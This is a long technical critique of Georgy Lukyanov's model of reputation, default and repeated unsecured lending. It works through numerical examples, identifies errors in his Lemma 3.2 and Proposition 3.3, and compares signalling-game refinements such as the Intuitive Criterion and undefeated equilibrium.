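The β² threshold has a simpler explanation. If the new loan exactly covers the old debt, the two payments at date 1 cancel, and the honest borrower has in effect taken one long loan. He receives π0 × R2 at date 0 and repays R2 at date 2. At date 0, he values each unit due at date 2 at only β², so the long loan has to clear a threshold of β², which is lower than the β for a one-period loan.

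In the lending game with fixed terms, where the threshold depended on lenders' potential losses, the required reputation also fell from q to q² when a second loan became possible. Here lenders can adjust the terms to break even at any positive reputation, so the limit depends on how much an honest borrower will pay.

A risky first loan can also be too large. With a second loan of 100 and a reputation of 0.85, the gain falls to zero when the first debt reaches 180. At a reputation of 0.95, the honest borrower gains on the first loan too, so he wants it to be as large as possible. He could receive 190 at date 0 by promising to repay 200 at date 1 from his income and the second loan. He would then consume nothing at either later date, but his payoff would be 190, more than the 184.5 from the safe loan above.

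### When the strategic borrower sometimes repays

If the second loan exactly equals the first debt, a strategic borrower may randomise. Lukyanov gives his probability of default at date 1 as

δ1 = 1 − (π0 / (1 − π0)) × (R2 / b1 − 1).

This follows from Bayes' rule. Repayment has to raise the borrower's reputation to b1 / R2, so that the second lender breaks even.

Suppose the borrower will owe 100 at date 2 and his starting reputation is 0.85. The first lender advances 85 in every case below. The gains are those of the honest borrower, measured in date-0 value.

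| First debt and second loan | Reputation after repayment | Chance that a strategic borrower defaults at date 1 | Gain on first loan | Gain on second loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 37% | 4 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 70% | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100% | −5 | 9 |

The total gain is 4 in every row. When strategic borrowers repay more often, the first loan is cheaper, but repayment is weaker evidence that a borrower is honest, so the second loan is more expensive. These effects cancel because the honest borrower always receives 85 at date 0 and repays 100 at date 2.

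The size of the first debt affects when strategic borrowers default. Of 1,000 borrowers, 150 are strategic. With a first debt of 100, all 150 default at date 1. With a first debt of 95, about 105 default at date 1 and the other 45 at date 2. The second lender is therefore right to charge a premium to borrowers who have never missed a payment, since those 45 are among them.

The first debt can't go below 90 in this arrangement. If it were 87, repayment would raise the reputation only to 0.87, and an honest borrower would decline the second loan. The strategic borrower would then have no reason to repay even occasionally. So randomising allows repayment to be weaker evidence of honesty, but the reputation after repayment must still reach β.

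### What the published lemma gets right

Lukyanov collects these results in Lemma 3.2:

| Starting reputation | Range when β = 0.9 | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below β² | Below 0.81 | Autarky only |
| From β² up to β | 0.81 up to 0.90 | Autarky, a risky first loan, or a first loan that strategic borrowers sometimes repay |
| β or above | 0.90 or above | All of these, and a safe first loan |

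The thresholds are correct, but some of the limits on loan size are not. When strategic borrowers randomise, the lemma allows R2 to be as large as y1 + y2, which in the example would let an honest borrower owe 200 at a date when he has only 100. The correct limit is y2, which Lukyanov's proof imposes at the start. The lemma also omits the requirement that b1 be at least β × R2, and that requirement rules out the first debt of 87.

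The lemma limits R1 to y1 + b1 for safe first loans. This limit ensures that an honest borrower can pay, but not that a strategic borrower will want to. With a reputation of 0.95 and a second loan of 95, it would allow a first debt of 150. A strategic borrower would not pay 150 to receive 95, so a lender who advanced 150 at par would get back only 142.5 on average. The repayment rule in the proof gives the correct limit, R1 ≤ b1.

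### How much depends on the assumptions

These examples depend heavily on linear utility, which makes the honest borrower willing to pledge his entire last income for a small gain. A borrower who wanted something to live on at every date would not do that. Lukyanov acknowledges that with a more conventional utility function, borrowing would depend much more on how income was spread over time, and the result would be less clean. The figures β and β² are therefore specific to the linear case. The repayment rule is more general, because a strategic borrower who keeps his date-2 income either way compares b1 with R1 as long as he prefers more consumption to less at date 1.

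It also matters that incomes are known. If an honest borrower suffered an infinite penalty from every default, even a tiny chance of being unable to pay would keep him from borrowing. Lukyanov suggests an alternative in which honest borrowers never default by choice but suffer no extra penalty when they have no money. A lender who could not see their income would then be unsure whether a default was deliberate, so a borrower who defaulted would keep some of his reputation. This would make a risky first loan less attractive to an honest borrower in one respect, since he could pay the premium and then lose the cheap second loan through bad luck.

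Honesty might also vary by degree. Each borrower might have his own private cost of defaulting, and default whenever the debt exceeded it. Lenders would then learn less about him from his repaying a small debt than a large one. Lukyanov leaves open how far his results would hold in that setting.

He is more confident about changing who makes the offers. He argues that the results for unsecured loans would probably be the same if lenders proposed the contracts and competed to give honest borrowers the best terms. He kept the borrower as the proposer because competition between lenders' offers may leave no equilibrium once the model includes collateral.

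### Why autarky remains possible

Even a borrower with a high reputation may get no loan. If lenders assume that anyone who asks for money is strategic, they refuse every request, and an honest borrower has nothing to gain by asking.

The lending equilibria depend on a similar suspicion, because Lukyanov has lenders treat a borrower who departs from the expected contract as strategic. Some equilibria depend on it more than others. In a half-sized version of the risky loan, the borrower receives 42.93, owes 50.5, and can then borrow 50 at par. An honest borrower who had repaid the 50.5 would prefer to borrow 100 at par, and if lenders agreed to that, a strategic borrower would repay the 50.5 too. The half-sized plan therefore survives only if lenders refuse the larger request. When the first debt is 101, the honest borrower already has the largest second loan he can repay, so he has no reason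 to ask for a different one.

At a reputation of 0.85, the honest borrower gains 3.95 from that plan, but when Lukyanov selects a single equilibrium in Proposition 3.3, he chooses autarky for every reputation below β.

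## What would a binding promise about the next loan add?

Lukyanov blames this outcome on the borrower's freedom to choose his next loan. He argues that some borrowers with reputations below β could get credit if they could bind themselves at date 0 to the loan they will take at date 1.

### What the promise buys

In Lukyanov's example, the borrower has the same income y at dates 1 and 2 and a reputation π0 between β² and β. At date 0, he makes a binding promise to borrow π0 × y at date 1 and owe y. With an income of 100, β = 0.9 and a reputation of 0.85, he would borrow 85 and owe 100. Because that loan is certain to follow, a strategic borrower will repay a first debt of 85, so the date-0 lender can safely lend 85 at par.

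An honest borrower consumes the 85 at date 0. At date 1 the new loan pays off the old one, and he consumes his income of 100. At date 2 he hands over his whole income. This is worth 85 + 0.9 × 100 = 175 to him at date 0, compared with 171 in autarky. In general, he gets (π0 + β) × y with the promise and β × (1 + β) × y in autarky. The difference is (π0 − β²) × y, which is positive whenever π0 is above β².

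The borrower's whole gain comes from the first loan. Borrowing 85 at par is worth 8.5 to him, while the second loan costs him 5 at date 1, or 4.5 in date-0 value. If the first loan were smaller than 45, the promise would cost him more than it brought in.

By date 1 he would be 5 better off if he broke the promise and declined the second loan, and 13.5 better off if he broke it and lenders let him borrow 85 at par. Only a penalty at least as large as his gain would hold him to the promise. His honesty doesn't provide such a penalty, because he is averse to defaulting and declining a loan is not a default. The lenders wouldn't lose by releasing him either, because the date-0 lender already has his money back and the date-1 lender only expected to break even.

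### The same payoff without a promise

The risky first loan, on which he owes 101, already gives the honest borrower 174.95 without any promise. For other first debts R1 just above 100, his payoff is

180 − 0.05 × R1,

which approaches 175 as R1 falls towards 100.

Lukyanov's Lemma 3.2 allows this equilibrium. He says he selects the equilibrium that is best for the honest borrower, so he should choose this one, which gives that borrower 174.95, over autarky, which gives 171. Yet he selects autarky in Proposition 3.3, even though the strategic borrower also does better in this equilibrium and lenders break even.

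The discrepancy comes from a borrowing limit that Lukyanov writes as R̄1:

R̄1 = max{(π0 − β) × y2 / (1 − β), 0}.

R̄1, the largest first debt that both types would repay, is 50 at a reputation of 0.95. An honest borrower who has just repaid R1 can ask for a new loan of up to R1 at par, which gains him up to 0.1 × R1. He can instead ask for 95 and owe 100, as a strategic borrower also would, which gains him 5. If R1 is above 50, he prefers the loan at par. A strategic borrower then has no reason to repay, so the first loan is not safe.

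This reasoning also casts doubt on the safe first loan of 90 at the same reputation. That loan can be sustained only if lenders would suspect that a borrower who repaid 90 and then asked for 89 at par was strategic, even though a strategic borrower would lose by doing this.

Below β, an honest borrower loses by taking the larger second loan, so R̄1 is zero and no first loan is safe. The derivation is sound up to this point. But Lukyanov's proof of Proposition 3.3 also uses R̄1 as the limit on what the borrower can borrow after repaying a risky first loan. Repaying that loan proves the borrower honest, so he can then borrow at par up to his full date-2 income.

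At a reputation of 0.85 and with R̄1 equal to zero, the contract in the proof is a first loan of 85 with a debt of 100 and no second loan. The table compares this contract with what the borrower could do after repaying.

| Honest borrower | No second loan, as in the proof | Second loan at par |
|---|---|---|
| Receives at date 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Repays at date 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Borrows at date 1 | 0 | 100 |
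| Consumes at date 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Consumes at date 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Total value at date 0 | 85 + 0 + 81 = 166 | 85 + 90 + 0 = 175 |

Autarky is worth 171, so the proof rules out a loan that appears to leave the honest borrower 5 worse off than autarky, although it could leave him 4 better off. This calculation assumes, as Lukyanov's proof does, that a strategic borrower defaults when he is indifferent. Raising the debt to 101 makes that assumption unnecessary and lowers the honest borrower's payoff by only 0.05.

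Since Lukyanov selects the best equilibrium for the honest borrower, he should choose the one in which lenders expect a request for a second loan at date 1 and grant it. One could defend the proposition by supposing that lenders expect no request and treat anyone who makes one as strategic, so the borrower can't get the loan at par. Such beliefs can support an equilibrium with no second loan, but they don't rule out the equilibrium in which lenders grant it.

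In explaining R̄1, Lukyanov also notes that an honest borrower with a reputation below β would roll over his first debt at par. He correctly concludes that a strategic borrower would default on the first loan. The loan is therefore risky, but an honest borrower may still want it.

### How far the error reaches

The same limit lowers the payoffs in Proposition 3.3 at higher reputations. With β = 0.9 and an income of 100 at each date, the honest borrower's payoffs are as follows.

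| Starting reputation | Under Proposition 3.3 | Best available without a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 171 | 171 |
| 0.85 | 171 | Just under 175 |
| 0.90 | 171 | 180 |
| 0.95 | 183 | 190 |

At 0.95, under the proposition, he borrows 142.5 and owes 150, then borrows 50 at par. But an honest borrower who had repaid 150 could borrow 100 at par, so he would not stop at 50. Since he can borrow more later, he can promise more at date 0, which gives him the payoff of 190.

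Lukyanov also concludes that a borrower with rising income and a reputation somewhat above β should begin with a safe loan. This conclusion depends on the same limit. Suppose a borrower earns 50 at date 1 and 100 at date 2, and has a reputation of 0.92. Autarky is worth 126. Under Proposition 3.3, he takes a safe first loan of 20, then a loan of 92 with a debt of 100, for a payoff of 129.8. He could instead borrow 138 against a debt of 150 and repay it with his date 1 income and a new loan of 100 at par, for a payoff of 138.

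The risky first loan is better at every reputation from β up to 1, however fast income grows. Its advantage over the safe loan in the proposition is

(π0 − β) × y1 + β × (1 − π0) × y2,

and neither term can be negative. The intermediate range in which the honest borrower prefers to start safely therefore disappears.

Lukyanov's extension to more than three dates has a similar problem. He assumes that an honest borrower who has sold his collateral asset will take a loan only if his reputation is already at least β. The loan with a debt of 101 is a counterexample, because the borrower takes it at a reputation of 0.85 to get the cheap loan that follows. Lukyanov also relies on the autarky result in his analysis of collateral, where he considers only reputations below β.

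These calculations use the accepted manuscript, which Lukyanov posted in September 2025. The *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* published the article in November 2023. The article's entry in the Institut Polytechnique de Paris research portal has the same abstract and no correction notice. *Georgy Lukyanov*, his author page in the economics research index RePEc, also lists no correction or comment. The few citing works it lists include a paper on the repo market and a later paper by Lukyanov. This is only weak evidence that no one has noticed the problem, because RePEc says it has analysed only a minority of works for citations.

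### What the promise does change

At a reputation of 0.85, the promise makes the first loan safe and moves the default premium to the second.

| | With the promise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First loan | Receives 85, owes 85 | Receives 85.85, owes 101 |
| Second loan | Receives 85, owes 100 | Receives 100, owes 100 |
| Interest on the first loan | 0 | 17.6% |
| Interest on the second loan | 17.6% | 0 |
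| When a strategic borrower defaults | Date 2 | Date 1 |
| Honest borrower's payoff | 175 | 174.95 |
| Strategic borrower's payoff | 256 | 256.85 |

The small differences in payoffs disappear as the first debt in the right-hand column approaches 100. Of 1,000 such borrowers, 150 eventually default in either case. Without the promise, these 150 default at date 1, and the borrowers who repaid can then borrow more cheaply. With the promise, strategic borrowers repay too, so credit becomes more expensive after a repayment.

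The payoffs are so similar because both arrangements amount to nearly the same long loan, in which the borrower receives about 85 at date 0 and owes 100 at date 2. The promise changes which lender bears the risk of default, but not how much an honest borrower must pay for that risk.

The promise would not raise his best payoff at higher reputations either. At a reputation of 0.95, he can already borrow 190 at date 0 by pledging all 200 of his future income. Lenders could not advance more without expecting a loss, and he values money at date 0 more than money later. At reputations below β², borrowing is not worthwhile for him under any arrangement, even with a promise. With linear utility and known incomes, being unable to make the promise lowers his best payoff only if something prevents him from using the risky first loan.

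### When the promise would be worth having

Suppose a rule allows date-0 lenders to hold only safe loans, while date-1 lenders may take risks. Without the promise, a borrower with a reputation of 0.85 gets no first loan, so he cannot prove his honesty. He then doesn't want the second loan at the price available to someone with his reputation. He ends up with 171, compared with 175 if the promise were binding.

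Under the same rule, the promise would also help a borrower with a reputation of 0.95. Without it, he can safely borrow at most 50 at date 0 and 95 at date 1, for a payoff of 180.5. With it, he can borrow 95 at both dates, for a payoff of 185. Here R̄1 is the correct limit, because lenders know he would abandon the larger second loan for one at par if the first debt exceeded 50.

A ceiling on interest rates could have a similar effect. At a reputation of 0.85, the cheapest first loan without a promise is the one that strategic borrowers sometimes repay. The borrower receives 85 and owes at least 90, so the interest is at least 5.9%. With a 5% ceiling on first loans, he could borrow only with the promise.

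*The Effect of Credit Market Competition on Lending Relationships* presents a model, with evidence from small businesses, in which creditors finance credit-constrained firms more readily when lenders compete less, because they can capture more of the benefit of helping those firms. A lender that expects to keep a customer has a reason to offer affordable credit early. A promise to take a particular later loan would also tie the borrower to future credit, but in Lukyanov's model this can't finance cheap early lending, since competition leaves lenders no profit on the later loan.

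### If income is uncertain

A risky first loan leaves the borrower with a larger debt at date 1, which matters if his income might fail. Suppose he has a 10% chance of earning nothing at date 1 and otherwise earns 100. His date-2 income is still certain to be 100.

With the promise, the borrower owes 85 and receives a new loan of 85, so he can repay even in a bad year. With the risky loan, he owes 101, and a new loan of 100 leaves him 1 short. If he suffers infinitely from any default, he will refuse the risky loan at date 0. The promise would then leave him 4 better off than autarky.

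The risky loan remains possible in Lukyanov's alternative version, where a forced default brings no extra penalty. If lenders can't see the borrower's income, the date-0 lender expects an honest borrower to repay only 90% of the time, and lends about 77 against the debt of 101. In a bad year the borrower defaults, his reputation falls to about 0.36, and he loses the loan at par. His overall gain from the arrangement falls from 3.95 to about 3.56, whereas he would still gain 4 from the binding promise.

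The honest borrower is only 1 short in this example. A first debt of exactly 100 would avoid the problem if strategic borrowers were certain to default when indifferent. Otherwise the old debt must exceed the new loan, and the honest borrower has to pay the difference from his own income. The larger this difference, the more he depends on having a good year.

Uncertainty about date-2 income creates a different problem. Suppose everyone learns at date 1 that the borrower will earn only 60 at date 2. At a reputation of 0.85, a promise to borrow against all of it would raise 51. A strategic borrower would not repay 85 to get a loan of 51, so the date-0 lender could no longer count on repayment from both types. Under the risky arrangement, an honest borrower with his usual date-1 income of 100 could still repay the 101 by borrowing at par against his date-2 income.

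## What should lenders infer from an offer they did not expect?

Many of the equilibria so far depend on lenders refusing requests they did not expect. For example, in the plan that begins with a safe loan of 90, a borrower with a reputation of 0.95 then asks for 95 and promises to repay 100. If he asked for anything else, lenders would take him for a strategic borrower and turn him down, so the plan is believable only if that suspicion is reasonable.

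### Suspicion can support almost any contract

Suppose a borrower with a reputation of 0.95 is about to take his last loan. Honest and strategic borrowers both ask for 9.5 and promise to repay 10, and lenders refuse every other request because they think only a strategic borrower would make it. An honest borrower gains 0.5 from this loan. He would gain 5 by borrowing 95 and promising to repay 100, but lenders would refuse.

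This is an equilibrium, and it satisfies sequential rationality because a lender who thinks the borrower is strategic is right to refuse him. Bayes' rule can't correct the lender's belief, because nobody makes any other request in this equilibrium. The same suspicion could support an equilibrium with a loan of 47.5 against 50, a loan of 95 against 100, or no loan.

Economists call this a signalling game: one player with private information acts, and another draws a conclusion from the action and responds. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Signaling Games* that such games often have many equilibria for this reason. Sequential equilibrium does not help much, since it places little or no restriction on beliefs after an unexpected action, as Ray (2006) notes in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*. Theorists have therefore proposed extra rules, called refinements, about which beliefs are reasonable.

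### The Intuitive Criterion

*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) proposed the Intuitive Criterion, one of the most widely used refinements. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) sets it out in two steps, which in a lending game are as follows.

1. Take a request that nobody makes in equilibrium. For each type, find the best payoff he could get from it if lenders held whatever belief suited him most. Rule out any type whose best payoff is still below what he gets in equilibrium.
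2. Suppose lenders believe that the request came from one of the remaining types. If one of those types would then gain from making the request, even if lenders responded in the worst way consistent with that belief, the equilibrium fails.

Cho and Kreps illustrated the idea with a man who eats breakfast in front of someone who wants to fight him only if he is weak. A strong man prefers beer and a weak man prefers quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. In one equilibrium, both types eat quiche because the observer would fight anyone who drank beer. He doesn't fight quiche eaters, because nine men in ten are strong. But a weak man already has his favourite breakfast and no fight, so he could not gain by drinking beer. The observer should conclude that a beer drinker is strong and leave him alone. A strong man would then order beer, so the equilibrium fails.

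Wolitzky describes the reasoning as an implicit speech by the player. In the lending game, the borrower would in effect tell the lender, "You should believe I am honest, because a strategic borrower would have no reason to ask for this."

### A request made after repayment

The borrower has already repaid his first loan when he asks for a second. Lukyanov nevertheless uses the size of the new request to infer what kind of borrower repaid, and treats a borrower who asks for less than he has just paid as honest.

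That conclusion is sound only if the borrower already planned the smaller request when he repaid. A strategic borrower might repay 90 because he expects to borrow 95, and then ask for 60. The later request can't change who repaid, so if both types were certain to repay, 95% of the borrowers who did so are honest. Lenders can learn a borrower's type from an unexpected request only if one type would now prefer it to the expected loan and the other would not.

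Suppose the borrower asks for 94 and promises to repay 94, instead of asking for 95 and promising to repay 100 as expected. The table shows what each type of borrower gains from the last loan, valued at date 1.

| Type | Expected loan: receives 95, owes 100 | Unexpected loan: receives 94, owes 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 95 | 94 at most |
| Honest | 5 | 9.4 |

A strategic borrower won't repay either loan, so he cares only about how much he receives. He would lose 1 by making the unexpected request, whatever lenders believed. An honest borrower receives 1 less but owes 6 less. Under the Intuitive Criterion, lenders must therefore believe that the request came from an honest borrower. They can safely grant it, and an honest borrower would rather make it. The equilibrium with the loan of 95 fails. (A lender just breaks even on a loan at par, but if the borrower offered to repay 94.5, the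 lender would make a profit and an honest borrower would still gain 8.95.)

The same argument applies to any last loan that both types take and only honest borrowers repay. Let R be the amount owed and π the borrower's reputation when he asks for the loan. By asking for slightly less at par, an honest borrower can increase his gain by almost β × (1 − π) × R. This increase is positive whenever lenders have any doubt about him.

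The safe first loan also fails, even when the first debt is small. A strategic borrower repays it only because he expects a large second loan, and no such loan passes the test. Lukyanov's limit of 50 on the safe first debt at this reputation depends on what he infers from the size of the new request. But a borrower who has repaid only 20 can also ask for 94 at par, and a strategic borrower would still prefer the expected 95.

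First loans fail for the same reason if strategic borrowers sometimes repay them. The second loan again carries a premium, and an honest borrower can ask for a slightly smaller loan without a premium.

Lukyanov says that attributing unexpected requests to the strategic type is consistent with the Intuitive Criterion. He argues that at date 1 an honest borrower may need the new loan to repay the old one. If lenders refused him, he would have to default and suffer an infinite loss, so he has more to lose from an unexpected request than a strategic borrower does. But this assumes that lenders will refuse the request, whereas the first step in applying the criterion is to work out what each type would get if lenders held the most favorable belief about him. Also, in the example the borrower earns 100 and owes 90, so he could repay without a new loan.

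### The risky first loan

At a reputation of 0.85, the borrower can take a risky first loan and then borrow 100 at par. Suppose he receives 85 from the first loan and owes 100 on it, and a strategic borrower defaults when indifferent. Compared with autarky, an honest borrower gains 4 and a strategic one gains 85.

An honest borrower might try the same approach at date 0 by asking for 84 at par. If lenders took him to be honest, he would be much better off. But so would a strategic borrower, who could repay the 84 at date 1, borrow 100 as a borrower with a perfect record, and default on that. His gain would be

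84 + 0.9 × (100 − 84) = 98.4.

This is more than 85, so lenders can reasonably suspect that the request came from a strategic borrower. If they refuse it, the original plan survives.

No other first loan would be better for the honest borrower. In this plan, the strategic borrower gains 81 more than the honest borrower, which is the date-0 value of a debt of 100 due at date 2. If lenders believed that a borrower making a different first request was honest, they would later lend him 100 at par. A strategic borrower could take that loan and default, so he would again gain at least 81 more than an honest one. Any request that raised the honest borrower's gain above 4 would therefore raise the strategic borrower's gain above 85.

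The version with a first debt of 101 narrowly fails the Intuitive Criterion. In that version, an honest borrower gains 3.95 and a strategic one gains 85.85, a difference of 81.9. Suppose the borrower instead asks for 85.5 and owes 100. An honest borrower would then gain 4.5, which is more than before, while a strategic one would gain at most 85.5, which is less. Under this criterion, the plan therefore needs the assumption that strategic borrowers default when indifferent.

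Larger first loans fail the test by a wider margin. At a reputation of 0.95, the honest borrower's best plan without a promise was to borrow 190 against a repayment of 200. If he asked instead for 180 against 185 and lenders thought him honest, his payoff would rise from 190 to 193.5. A strategic borrower would lose 10 by making the same request, because he planned to default and cared only about the size of the loan. The best plan that passes the test at this reputation has a first loan of 95 against 100 and gives the honest borrower 185.

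Lukyanov argues that at date 0 both types would be equally unwilling to make a request that revealed them as strategic. This again assumes the suspicion it is meant to justify. The first loan of 85 against 100 passes the test because a strategic borrower might benefit from an unexpected request.

### Promises and stronger tests

A binding promise about the second loan does not solve this problem. With the promise, a borrower with a reputation of 0.85 takes 85 at par and then 85 against 100. He could instead promise to take two loans of 84, both at par. A strategic borrower would then gain 84 instead of 85, because the promise would stop him from taking a larger loan later, while an honest borrower's gain would rise from 4 to about 16.

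So the original promise fails the Intuitive Criterion. If borrowers can make binding promises, the risky first loan without a promise fails too, because an honest borrower would have the same alternative. The power to commit could then leave the honest borrower worse off, because being able to distinguish himself would rule out the loans he would otherwise have received.

Wolitzky also describes a stricter test, called D1. Under D1, lenders rule out a type of borrower if every response that would make him willing to send an unexpected message would make another type strictly better off sending it. A strategic borrower would request 84 at par at date 0 only if lenders accepted with at least 86% probability, even if he could count on borrowing 100 later. An honest borrower would make the same request if the probability were just 48%, even with no later loan. D1 therefore requires lenders to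 believe that the request came from an honest borrower, so the risky first loan fails the test.

Autarky passes both tests. When nobody is borrowing, a strategic borrower would gain from any loan lenders might grant, so lenders can always suspect that an unexpected offer comes from him. D1 therefore gives some support to Lukyanov's conclusion that borrowers with reputations below β get no credit, but he doesn't use D1 to reach it.

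### A market with only one loan

The failure of the last loan is an example of a more general result. In Li's debt market, an issuer offers an interest rate r, and an investor who sees it chooses how much to invest, i. The investment is worth 2i to the issuer, who owes i + ri. If the issuer refuses to pay, a court seizes the issuer's endowment, θ, and gives it to the investor. The investor's cost is i + i²/2. This gives the following payoffs:

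| | Issuer | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer repays | i − ri | ri − i²/2 |
| Issuer defaults | 2i − θ | θ − i − i²/2 |

The issuer repays if the endowment is at least as large as the debt. An investor who is certain of repayment invests i = r, which gives the issuer r − r². This payoff is highest at a rate of 0.5, where the debt is 0.75. An issuer whom the investor knows to have a smaller endowment can't credibly offer that rate, and instead offers the highest rate that the endowment θ can support, given by r × (1 + r) = θ. With an endowment of 0.1, the rate is about 0.092 and the issuer's payoff is about 0.083.

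Now suppose investors can't see the issuer's endowment, which is 0.1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise above 0.3. In one equilibrium, every issuer offers a rate of 0.5. The investor allows for the chance of default and invests 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the debt with interest is 0.3. Issuers with the larger endowment repay, while those with 0.1 default. Li calls this default-separation, because the issuers make the same offer and reveal their types only when payment is due.

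An issuer with the larger endowment could instead offer a rate slightly below 0.2, such as 0.19:

| Offer | Investment | Payoff with endowment of 0.1 | Payoff with larger endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone offers 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One issuer offers 0.19 and the investor expects repayment | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Everyone offers 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

An issuer who intends to default cares only about the amount invested, not the interest rate, and would lose from the lower offer even if the investor were certain of repayment. An issuer who intends to repay would gain from it. Under the Intuitive Criterion, the investor must therefore conclude that the offer came from an issuer who will repay, which rules out the equilibrium at 0.5.

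Li proves that this happens to every such equilibrium. An investor who fears default invests less than he would if he were sure of repayment. An issuer who will repay can therefore offer a lower rate and lose only a little investment, provided the offer removes the investor's doubt. In every equilibrium that survives, all issuers earn what the issuer with the smallest endowment would earn if investors could see that endowment. No issuer has to accept less, because any issuer can offer the rate that the smallest-endowment issuer would offer, and all of them would repay at that rate. The result holds however rare the smallest endowment is.

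In the example, everyone is worse off when all issuers offer 0.092 than when they all offer 0.5. Both kinds of issuer earn less, and the investor's expected payoff is about 0.004 instead of 0.04.

Li concludes that if a credit rating groups issuers into bands, each issuer borrows on the terms that suit the weakest in its band. Disclosing more information helps only if it separates some issuers from the weakest type in the market. Li also extends the result to government agencies that may refuse to pay suppliers. If suppliers can't tell agencies apart, an agency facing heavy penalties for non-payment gets no better terms than the one facing the lightest.

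The last loan in Lukyanov's model works much the same way, except that the lender can seize nothing after a default. In Li's formula, the rate, the investment and every issuer's payoff approach zero as the smallest endowment does. Lukyanov's last loan likewise disappears whenever lenders have any doubt about the borrower.

Li contrasts these findings with work by Marina Halac and others on repeated relationships, where people keep their promises to preserve the relationship and private information does affect contracts. Li suggests that the difference comes either from the repetition or from how those models select an equilibrium. Lukyanov's model provides some evidence that repetition matters by itself. The risky first loan passes the same Intuitive Criterion that eliminates the last loan, because a strategic borrower who seems honest at date 0 can exploit that reputation at date 1.

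### What happens to everyone else's beliefs?

The case against the last loan of 95 has a weakness. Suppose honest borrowers switch to asking for 94 at par. Anyone who still asks for 95 against 100 must then be strategic, so lenders will refuse him. A strategic borrower who understands this will also ask for 94, since 94 is better than nothing. But if both types ask for 94, lenders expect to get back only 0.95 × 94 = 89.3, so they should refuse that request too.

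The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised this objection. The Intuitive Criterion changes what lenders believe about the unexpected request but not about the expected one. A strategic borrower is supposed to stay with the loan of 95 because it pays him more, even though lenders would no longer grant it once honest borrowers had stopped requesting it. Cho and Kreps discussed the objection and admitted that their criterion was "not completely intuitive".

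The result is especially odd when strategic borrowers are rare. With a reputation of 0.999, an honest borrower could get 99.9 against a promise of 100, a gain of 9.9. The Intuitive Criterion rules out this loan, so he gains nothing. If lenders were certain he was honest, he would gain 10.

Zeng finds a similar jump in a model of workers who use education to signal their ability. Suppose 10% of workers produce 1 and the rest produce 2. If no one bought education, they would all earn 1.9. The Intuitive Criterion instead selects an outcome in which the abler workers buy enough education to distinguish themselves. They keep 1.5 after paying for it, while the others earn 1, so both groups are worse off.

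### Undefeated equilibrium

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, argued that the logical foundations of some refinements were faulty, and proposed undefeated equilibrium instead. Under their approach, the receiver interprets an unexpected message by looking for another equilibrium in which some types send it. If each of those types does at least as well there as in the original equilibrium, and at least one does better, the receiver should believe that those types sent the message. If the original equilibrium depends on a different belief, it is defeated.

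In autarky at a reputation of 0.85, nobody asks for 85 against 100. Both types do so in the equilibrium with the risky first loan, and both are better off there than in autarky. Lenders who receive this request should therefore still believe that the borrower is honest with probability 0.85. They break even on those terms, so they can accept, and autarky is defeated. This conflicts with Lukyanov's choice of autarky in Proposition 3.3.

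The two refinements also give different results for the last loan. At a reputation of 0.95, both types of borrower prefer borrowing 95 against a promised repayment of 100 to not borrowing, so that loan defeats autarky in the game that starts at date 1. The Intuitive Criterion leaves only autarky in that game. In Li's market, the equilibrium with a rate of 0.5 defeats the one with a rate of 0.092 because both kinds of issuer prefer it.

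Undefeated equilibrium does not always select the best equilibrium for the honest type, although Lukyanov describes it as doing so. At a reputation of 0.85, the borrower could start with a larger loan of 127.5 against 150. An honest borrower would then get 172.5 and a strategic one 298.5. The honest borrower prefers the smaller first loan, but the strategic borrower prefers the larger one, so neither equilibrium defeats the other. Zeng notes that the test often leaves several outcomes in the education model. He proposes a different rule that, in games of that kind, selects the outcome in which the highest type does best.

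At 0.85, only one of the plans in Lukyanov's lemma passes both the Intuitive Criterion and the undefeated equilibrium test, a first loan of 85 against 100, followed by 100 at par. The Intuitive Criterion rules out first debts above 100, and the equilibrium with a first debt of exactly 100 defeats autarky and the smaller plans. At 0.95, no plan passes both tests, because the Intuitive Criterion rules out the loan of 190 against 200, but that loan defeats every plan the criterion allows.

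### Evidence for each refinement

In *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, Schmidt and Buell (2014) tested the two refinements in an experiment involving a firm and an outside investor. The Intuitive Criterion predicted participants' choices poorly, while undefeated equilibrium described them better. The result is useful because participants had to interpret another person's action without knowing what that person knew. But it doesn't show how people would interpret a loan request from someone who had just repaid a debt, where the repayment also matters.

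*Justified Communication Equilibrium* (Clark and Fudenberg, 2021) offers a theoretical argument on the other side. It studies people who learn from experience how others respond. While they are still learning, they sometimes try unusual messages, so receivers can find out who tends to send them. Every outcome that satisfies the paper's refinement also passes the Intuitive Criterion. Wolitzky points out that this approach avoids Stiglitz's objection, because receivers learn what an unusual message means from experience with people who have sent it.

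Which refinement is more convincing may therefore depend on the market. Credit-card lenders see millions of applications and can learn which borrowers ask for unusually small loans on good terms. A lender to a government may see only a few comparable requests in decades, so he has much less experience to draw on when one surprises him.

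## Can collateral stand in for the missing promise?

A borrower can offer a valuable asset as security. Lukyanov argues that doing so can help an honest borrower who cannot commit to his next loan. If the asset's price falls and he repays anyway, he shows lenders that he is honest, and he can then borrow cheaply.

The asset in the model is a single indivisible unit that pays no dividend. Its next price is equally likely to be anything between zero and twice today's price, so on average the price stays the same. The borrower can sell the asset at any date or pledge it for a loan. If he pledges it and defaults, the lender takes it and sells it at the current price. In the examples below, the asset is worth 100 at date 0, the borrower earns 100 at each of dates 1 and 2, and β is 0.9.

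### Pledging without a reputation

Suppose lenders know the borrower is strategic, and he pledges the asset for a loan on which he will owe 100. He will repay only if the asset turns out to be worth more than 100, which happens half the time. Otherwise he defaults, and the lender gets the asset, which is then worth 50 on average. The lender therefore expects to receive 75 and lends 75. The borrower keeps any value above 100, which averages 25 and is worth 22.5 to him at date 0. Pledging gives him 97.5 in total, less than the 100 he would have got by selling the asset.

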